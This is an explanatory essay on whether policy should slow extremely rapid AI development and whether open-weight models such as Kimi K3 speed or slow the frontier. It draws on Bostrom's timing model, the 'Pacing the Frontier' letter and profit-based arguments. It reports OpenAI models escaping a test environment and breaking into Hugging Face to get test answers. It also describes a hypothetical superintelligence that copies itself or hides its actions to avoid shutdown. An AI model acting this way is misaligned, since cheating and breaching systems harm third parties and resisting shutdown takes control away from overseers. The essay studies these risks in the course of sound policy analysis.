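# Should policy avoid extremely rapid AI development, and does open access to frontier models help or hurt?

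## What is meant by rapid development, the frontier and open access

Some people think AI may soon advance too quickly for safety research and public institutions to keep up, and that policy should prevent this. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, could help or hinder that aim. A strong free model cuts into the profits that pay for the next, better model, but it also puts advanced capability into many more hands, some of them malicious.

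The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought both views into the open. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the language model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. In the company's own tests, described in its launch post *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models. Public rankings roughly agreed. Nathan Lambert, who formerly built open models at the research institute Ai2, noted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it ranked second on one general index of model quality and third on another. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and did so that day. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found them as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Kimi K3 was the largest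 open-weight model to date.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had reacted on 17 July by writing that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending on things like chips and data centers). onusoz (2026), who reposted Ball's text in full, replied sarcastically that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science.

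Jack Clark (2026), by contrast, warned in *Import AI 465* that releasing K3's weights would mean "diffusing broadly uncontrollable powerful AI into the world", but also expected it to bring a boom in entrepreneurship. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, where Clark works, similarly said that nobody can withdraw weights after their release and that guarding or monitoring them is very hard (reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*). Ball, Clark and Amodei all work for companies whose best models are closed. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that such companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models.

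Ball's and Clark's claims are compatible, though they sound opposed. Ball was writing about how fast the best models improve, and Clark about who gets to use a model that already exists. Ball made both claims in the same post, and added that open models as capable as K3 probably make the world "a bit more dangerous", though not noticeably so yet.

### Four quantities

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up how capable the frontier is, how fast it moves, how far open models trail it, and how many people use AI.

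The *frontier* is the capability of the most advanced AI models at a given time, released or not. Public rankings are an imperfect guide to it because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Capability also varies by task, so it isn't really a single number. K3 came first in a public ranking of front-end coding. But in a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the two governments' testing bodies.

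The *speed* of the frontier is how much that capability rises in a month or a year. *Extremely rapid development* is progress, chiefly through automated AI research, that moves the frontier as far in months as it previously moved in years. K3's release did not immediately raise the frontier, because K3 was below it. The release could affect speed only indirectly, through what other developers and their investors did next.

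The *open lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Lambert thought K3 had cut it to perhaps three to five months. *Diffusion* is the spread of existing AI capability to more users and developers. Much of it can happen without any advance at the frontier. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, hospitals and machine shops would still spend years working out how to use the existing ones.

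A little notation shows how loosely the first three quantities hang together. Treat capability, for simplicity, as one number. Let F(t) be the frontier at time t and O(t) the best open-weight model. The open lag L is how far back one must go to find the frontier where open models are now:

O(t) = F(t − L)

If the frontier has been rising at a steady speed v, the gap in capability is F(t) − O(t) = v × L. If the lag falls from eight months to four while the frontier's speed doubles, the gap is the same as before. A shorter lag in months therefore doesn't show how much better the best closed models are. It also doesn't show whether the frontier is speeding up or slowing down, since the lag can shrink because open developers got faster or because closed ones slowed. Only the second would support Ball's view.

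Lambert distinguished most clearly between speed and diffusion. He agreed with Ball that strong open models will reduce investment at the frontier and delay the most transformative systems. But he also called them "accelerationist for AI diffusion", since they lower the price of entry and let a business adapt a model to its own work. An open release can therefore appeal both to people who want faster adoption and to people who fear the next generation of models and want it delayed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by more than 200 companies, is almost wholly about adoption. Its signatories wanted to see AI in factories, farms and classrooms, and said little about how soon the next frontier model should come.

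Some disagreements, however, are about facts rather than the meaning of words, including whether open models speed up or slow down AI research overall. The sarcastic reply to Ball was also about speed, but it contradicted Ball by arguing that sharing knowledge speeds up science and so should speed up AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists both effects in its overview of open models. Free models may reduce developers' revenue and discourage expensive research, but they may also accelerate research by letting more people take part.

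### How AI could speed up AI

People who worry about "extremely rapid development" mostly fear an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each model helps build the next, the next arrives sooner or is better, and it does a larger share of the work on its own successor. If research problems get harder faster than the AI researchers get better, the acceleration fades. If not, the loop could quickly lead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

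K3 is a small example of the loop's first step. According to Moonshot AI, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization late in K3's development. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on its chips, and faster ones make training and use cheaper. Moonshot also had K3 design a chip for a tiny model in a single 48-hour run, but tested the chip only in simulation. K3 worked on a compiler too, a tool that turns code into instructions for chips, but Clark observed that Moonshot did not report using it to train K3 itself. The kernel work was therefore production work, while the chip and compiler were demonstrations. The model did not decide what research to do in any of these cases.

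On 28 July, the day after K3's weights came out, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and Clark both signed. The signatories worried about automated research combined with *commercial pressure*, the push to build better models that comes from expected profits, investors and competition for customers. Ball expects open models to relieve that pressure.

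### Weights, source, methods and paid access

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to dials. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at low precision so that each takes up little more than half a byte. Anyone with the file of weights, the code to run it and enough hardware can run the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialized AI chips working together, so in practice most people would have to rent access from a company with a data center.

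A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or its licensees. Customers send in text and get text back, and the weights stay under the developer's control. At launch K3 cost $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens. A closed model can reach a great many people through paid access of this kind, while the developer can still watch for abuse, close accounts and maintain *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Even the signatories of the Microsoft letter, who favor open weights, granted that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

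An *open-source model* comes with its weights and enough code and information about its training for others to study and rebuild it. People often confuse it with an open-weight model. Beijing's city government announced K3 under the headline *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, although, according to the same announcement, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. When it did, the license required large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Open-source software licenses do not permit such restrictions, and Willison gave Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" instead.

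A published paper may explain how to train a model more cheaply without supplying a model. *Open access* is the general term for publishing weights, methods or both.

Capability can also spread from a closed model without anyone publishing anything. *Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's skill without transferring its weights. The technique is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. Anthropic objects to developers using it on an industrial scale on a competitor's model. Neither Ball nor Lambert thought distillation could account for most of K3's result.

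### Some hard cases

For eleven days, people outside Moonshot could use K3 but not download it. The Hugging Face page, *Upcoming release* (2026), showed a countdown clock and 230 people waiting. During that time K3 was a closed model that Moonshot had promised to open. Demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers, and within three days it stopped taking new subscriptions, so its supply of chips limited how widely K3 could spread. British and American government testers examined K3 in the same period and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. On 27 July seven other providers were already offering the model, most of them at Moonshot's price. The open lag therefore shrank that day, not when K3 launched on 16 July. Investors in rival companies, however, could revise their expectations as soon as they believed Moonshot's promise.

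Publishing a method without weights has almost the opposite effect. Academic researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, a design for the part of a model that keeps track of earlier text, in late 2024. According to Interconnects, close relatives of it were in K3 and Alibaba's latest Qwen models by mid-2026. A method can't be used to write a computer virus, or for anything else, until someone has paid to train a model with it, so publication did almost nothing for diffusion in the short run. But any laboratory, including the leading closed ones, can adopt a published method, and if it saves them computing power, the frontier moves faster.

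Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on the changes that made the model's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. A company that already has a better model gets little from the weights, but it might well want the information in the report.

Some open models are well behind their makers' best. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models but offer their most capable systems only through controlled services, and Alibaba long did the same with its largest models. Such a model spreads AI to more users, but it does not shorten the open lag if another developer's open model is already better, and it puts little pressure on the price of its maker's flagship. Releasing one is therefore very different from opening a frontier model.

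A developer can also hold back one ability and release the rest. In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skill. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Such a model can be months behind in one field and nearly level in another, so it may have no single open lag.

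### The two arguments

Some argue that open access slows development because a strong free model takes customers from companies that sell closed ones and forces those companies to cut prices, which reduces profits and investment in the next frontier model. They expect superintelligence to arrive later as a result, giving safety researchers and institutions more time to prepare.

Critics of open access argue that publishing weights and methods brings more developers close to the frontier, so more of them can pursue superintelligence and a few cautious leaders can no longer slow development by holding back. People who mean harm can also download the files, remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently.

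## Whether policy should avoid extremely rapid AI development

Both arguments take for granted that a slower frontier would be better. If speed were good, the lost profits that Ball expects would count against open models rather than for them. The case for avoiding extremely rapid development has four premises:

1. AI that does most AI research could make progress many times faster.
2. Safety research, lawmaking and defenses against misuse need time, and extra money can't fully replace it.
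3. Some mistakes with superintelligence could be permanent.
4. Governments can slow development without making things worse.

People who accept all four can still disagree about what to do and when. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the call in its newsletter. *Pacing the Frontier*, published by laboratory employees in July 2026, asked for much less.

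### Could automated research make progress much faster?

Some of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company's Claude models now produced more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A month earlier, Clark had estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

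When AI speeds up only programming, research as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes that half eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56, so the team works less than twice as fast. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Even then, the experiments would need chips, which take time to manufacture.

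Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI can do this harder part yet. They agree that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues still take automated research seriously, and plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

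Much AI research is easy to verify, however. Researchers can measure whether a kernel runs faster or whether a training method lowers a model's error on new text. AI could therefore speed up research considerably before it can write a paper that experts accept. There is good evidence for some acceleration but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, consisting largely of forecasts by people who can see unreleased models but also have an interest in how powerful those models seem.

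### Does safety work need time?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts K3's weights. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable research model. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had also forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

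The models were only trying to get a good test score, and ordinary security work stopped them. But OpenAI took days to find out what its own systems had done. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of such failures. At that pace, a company could be training its next model before it understands what went wrong with the last one.

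The research model was also never meant for public release, so a pre-release check would not have caught it. In the two months before, the US government had delayed several releases. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such delays slow the spread of new models, but a laboratory can keep advancing the frontier with models it never releases.

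One objection to slowing AI development is that AI can also speed up safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that safety research will move faster once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the work instead of studying weaker systems and guessing what will carry over. Bostrom expects weeks or months of rapid progress at that point, then perhaps a year of slower gains, then diminishing returns. On this view, an early pause wastes time that would be far more useful later.

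This is a good argument about when to slow down, and some people who favor slowing down accept it. One commenter, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used to think slowing down was pointless, and still thinks a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. But the commenter thinks AI agents now help the best alignment researchers so much that an extra six months might decide the outcome. Other work speeds up less, because legislatures still have to debate and vote, and thousands of organizations still have to repair their own software. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind also pointed out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

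### Could mistakes be permanent?

OpenAI could switch off its research model. People who fear superintelligence worry about a system that could prevent its own shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or hiding its actions until it was too powerful to stop. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Nobody can test this directly, and estimates of the danger vary enormously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors stopping, describes experts as divided over whether the chance of destroying civilization is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. The case for waiting doesn't depend on the higher figure. If a launch might be irreversible, waiting to learn more has some value, because a society that waits can still launch later but may be unable to undo a launch that fails.

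Bostrom replies that waiting is irreversible too, for the people who die in the meantime. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, and humanity would lose everything superintelligence could have done for it. Both points are correct, but extinction would kill everyone, which is a greater loss than the deaths superintelligence would have prevented during a year's delay.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

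*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet.

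A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. More people signed over the following days, including Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now of Safe Superintelligence, as Willison noted. Signatories were a small share of the workforce. One count reproduced by Mowshowitz, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But senior people were heavily represented, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. SpaceX's xAI was notably absent.

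Dean Ball, who also signed, did not know whether or when AI would need to be slowed deliberately, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. This is consistent with calling open models decelerationist. Open models might slow frontier development somewhat by lowering profits, but nobody could adjust that effect when a dangerous capability appeared, or switch it off afterwards.

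OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic had already argued in June for having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

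According to the signatories, companies are asking a government for a brake because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned another obstacle, antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if the capabilities are dangerous enough.

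The signatories also want different things. An OpenAI employee who goes by Roon would press a magic button for a global slowdown today, according to The AI Daily Brief. Carroll thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban may soon be urgent. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposes stopping and promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. The request was modest enough for all of them to sign, so the list is good evidence of widespread worry but not of support for any particular policy.

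Soares criticized the statement for understating the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the signatories had neither specified any interventions nor given lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risks. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would achieve much. The reader argued that employees have power over their managers, but that the US government is unwilling to hand important decisions on military technology to international bodies and was not swayed when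 physicists signed a letter against nuclear weapons.

Some politicians did respond. On 4 August, US Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the signatories in a press statement and called for clear, mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026). On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent hacking incidents a "warning shot". A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

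### Rivals who don't slow down

Most objections are to the claim that governments can slow AI without making matters worse. If American companies slow down and others don't, less careful developers may keep advancing the frontier. The problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers might both prefer that both slow down, yet each does better by carrying on, either to take the lead if the other slows down or to avoid falling behind if it doesn't.

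In practice the argument is mostly about China, and Kimi K3's release strengthened it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes American chief executives arguing that they can't slow down or China will catch up. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded that the US should not regulate AI, because "permissionless innovation" had won the country the internet.

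This is a strong objection to slowing down unilaterally, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that each side can verify. One view in Mowshowitz's post is that only the US and China would have to join at first. Bostrom suggests that if the two are equally advanced when dangerous systems are about to arrive, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

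It is fairly easy to check that data centers are idle, but idling them is very expensive. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A longer slowdown would have to let data centers keep serving customers, so inspectors would need to distinguish that work from automated research on the same chips. The technical tools that the signatories want would have to solve this problem, among others. Open-weight models add another problem, because anyone who has already downloaded a near-frontier model can keep doing research with it, whatever its developer later agrees to.

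Bostrom compares three ways of pausing. A developer with a clear lead could use some of that lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military and push AI work into secret programs with less oversight. An international ban could close that loophole, but it would need strict enforcement, which might lead towards a global police state. Weak enforcement would leave the work to whichever countries refused to join.

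### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also make the later advance more sudden. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years, but companies keep buying chips and the available computing power doubles every year. When the pause ends, developers have eight times as much computing power as when it began, and they may also have better algorithms. Several years' worth of progress could then arrive at once, in a society with no experience of the intermediate models. Bostrom adds that if a pause lasted long enough, ordinary consumer hardware might become able to run dangerous models, and nobody could then enforce the pause.

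How serious this is depends on what governments restrict. Less builds up if they also limit chip production, or if they let development continue slowly and lift the limits in stages. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips for training runs they couldn't carry out, although they might still want them for serving customers. Progress in algorithms is harder to hold back, since researchers can make some of it with modest hardware. The problem is therefore worst if governments halt all training and restrict nothing else, and smaller under the gradual pacing that the laboratory employees had in mind.

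A call for a pause can do harm whether or not governments act on it. If they pause too early and the pause seems pointless afterwards, they may be less willing to pause again when it would help. If they don't pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. Bostrom lists both among the ways a pause could backfire, and both are reasons to prepare for a slowdown before demanding one.

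### Human and organizational change

Kapoor and colleagues question whether the speed of frontier AI development matters as much as both sides assume. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on people and organizations, which are slow to change, than on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

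Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Reforming the trials might therefore save more lives than getting a better model a year sooner. They reason similarly about AI's dangers, and want a broad set of defenses, while many of the AI industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing the technology. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defenses. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

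Their argument weakens one reason to develop AI quickly. If hospitals and regulators take a decade to absorb each advance, delaying the next model by a year may harm patients less than it seems. The argument is less reassuring about accidents and attacks, because slow institutions delay only the harms that depend on them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need a hospital or ministry to adopt them first, and a criminal with a capable model needs nobody's approval. Slow institutions can also make fast progress more dangerous, because they would have to write the rules and repair the software.

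### The lives lost to delay

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would either end all such deaths immediately or kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay would then lead to up to 60 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, while each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction would save an expected 80 million lives. The delay would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion).

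Say the risk is 10% today. If developers launch now, the expected number of survivors is 7.2 billion. If they wait a year, 7.94 billion people are left to face the launch. Should the risk have fallen to 9% by then, the expected number of survivors is about 7.23 billion, and the wait was worthwhile. Should it have fallen only to 9.5%, the number is about 7.19 billion, and the wait cost more than it saved. (The exact threshold in this case is 0.68 points, because some of the people who died during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway.)

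Whether a year of safety work could achieve this depends heavily on how dangerous the launch is to begin with. If the risk is 2%, the work would have to remove more than a third of it, while if the risk is 50%, removing a hundredth would be enough. Optimists and pessimists about AI can therefore disagree about delay even if they have the same values and agree about how productive safety research is.

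Bostrom does a more elaborate version of this calculation, also counting only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

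(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97%. But few people propose never launching, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it would be best to wait. Let p be the risk of extinction today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With his values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, the formula gives these waits:

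| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and safety work is moderately effective. Waiting is mostly pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it achieves a great deal very quickly.

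The results depend heavily on the death rate, though. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best wait from eight months to more than eleven years, for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, far fewer people would die during the next few years of delay than the simple model implies.

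Under other assumptions Bostrom tries, people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, while giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens the wait, because they have less to lose and less time left. The paper's practical upshot is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing just before full deployment, for the months or few years when safety work achieves most. Bostrom stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

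The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom also favors a final pause, which requires that somebody be able to stop. In an intelligence explosion, a far more dangerous system might follow a dangerous one very quickly, and competitors would be close behind. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning therefore has reason to want the tools that the laboratory employees asked for, even while opposing any slowdown today.

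### Future generations and economic growth

The answer changes greatly if future people count too. Suppose a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. Extinction would then mean losing all of those lives as well as the 8 billion people now alive, while a year's delay would still mean losing about 60 million. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 1.008 trillion, or about 0.006 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the earlier threshold. With more future people, the threshold would be even lower. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work had already shown that very long delays could be justified on this basis.

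But a delay can also increase the risk of extinction, because superintelligence might help prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If these carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. A badly designed pause could also make AI itself more dangerous, in the ways described above. Counting future generations therefore favors delay only if it minimizes the total risk of extinction.

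In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the best-known argument that speed can reduce total risk. They concede that faster technological development may raise the risk per year in the short run, but give two reasons why it could lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. First, a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a 0.1% risk each year, the total risk is almost 5% if society takes 50 years to get through it, and about 2.5% if it takes 25. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise with wealth at first and fall later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, and faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

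In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity could be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. If so, even a short period of stagnation might be harmful. He also found that if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, society may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe.

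The argument works well for dangers that persist year after year, but less well for a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If launching an untested superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, launching it five years sooner doesn't reduce that risk, and may increase it if safety researchers have had less time to prepare. The 2024 argument also concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together, including those that protect people. But an intelligence explosion might speed up AI far more than anything else.

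A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also doubted the link between wealth and safety, arguing that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear defeat by a rival. The laboratory employees, who work in one of the richest industries in history, described much the same pressure in 2026.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a serious argument against stagnation and against slowing technology in general. Above that rate, however, faster growth adds to the total risk. If automated researchers improved safety methods and defenses as quickly as they improved AI, even very fast progress might stay below that rate. If they mainly improved AI, slowing AI alone could lower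 the total risk, provided that rivals slowed down too.

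## The argument that open models slow the frontier by cutting profits

Slowing AI usually seems to require a law or an agreement between rivals. Open-weight models might do some of the work without either, because a strong free model takes revenue from every closed developer at once, including those that would never agree to slow down. This is the idea behind Dean Ball's remark that such models are decelerationist. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

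1. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of money.
2. Companies and investors supply the money because they expect a profit.
3. A free model that is nearly as good limits what a closed developer can charge.
4. Expected profits therefore fall, developers spend less on the next model, and the frontier advances more slowly.

The argument's first step is well supported. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a current frontier training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an academic estimate that this cost has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $500 million on a frontier run today would need almost $7 billion for a frontier run in three years.

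Some companies have spent far less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shook the stock market in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose base model reportedly took less than $6 million of computing to train. But Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that later analyses questioned DeepSeek's efficiency claims. Catching up is also cheaper than going first. Nathan Lambert thinks this explains much of the Chinese developers' efficiency, since they can pursue what others have already shown to be possible. So low imitation costs don't show that the frontier is cheap to reach. If anything, they support Ball's argument, because they make strong free models more likely.

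Ball's remark was about capital spending, only part of which supports frontier research, because companies also use their chips and data centers to serve customers. Total spending could keep rising while less of it went into the next frontier model, so a boom in data centers would not by itself prove Ball wrong.

### Less profit and lower valuations

Lambert describes two ways open models could reduce investment at the frontier. Strong open models cut closed developers' profit margins, which leaves these companies less profit to reinvest in future models. They also lower investors' expectations of what the companies will be worth in the long run, so the companies raise less money when they sell shares.

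Lower valuations probably matter more for a developer that spends more than it earns, and they can reduce its funding before it loses any customers. Suppose investors expect a company eventually to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely, and want a 10% annual return. They will value the company at $100 billion, so it can raise about $10 billion by selling a tenth of itself. If they expect it to earn only $5 billion a year after a new open model is released, the same stake will raise only $5 billion. The company then has to sell twice as much ownership to pay for the same training run, or do a smaller one.

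Lambert doesn't expect these effects to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. He welcomes the resulting delay because it gives people more time to deal with the problems new capabilities bring. He also wants more people to have a say in how AI develops, since any one company would very likely struggle to control such an important technology safely.

Lambert would still like American companies to make the best models, and expects them to, partly because the US has larger capital markets. But open models discourage the investors who keep American companies ahead. Lambert can get both the delay and the American lead he wants only if the delay is modest, and nobody has a good estimate of how large it would be.

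### Taylor's model

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, worked out the effect on a closed laboratory's incentives with some simple algebra. Let f(x) be what a customer would pay each month to use a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x, and the laboratory's own model cost a larger amount, y. Since customers can have the open model for nothing, they will pay at most f(y) − f(x) for the better one. With n customers, the laboratory's revenue over m months is

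n × m × [f(y) − f(x)]

The better the open model, the less the laboratory earns. But a laboratory that already has a model needs to know how much *more* it would earn from an upgrade. If the upgrade costs z to train, the additional revenue is

n × m × [f(z) − f(x)] − n × m × [f(y) − f(x)] = n × m × [f(z) − f(y)]

The value of the open model, f(x), affects how much the laboratory earns but not how much it gains by upgrading.

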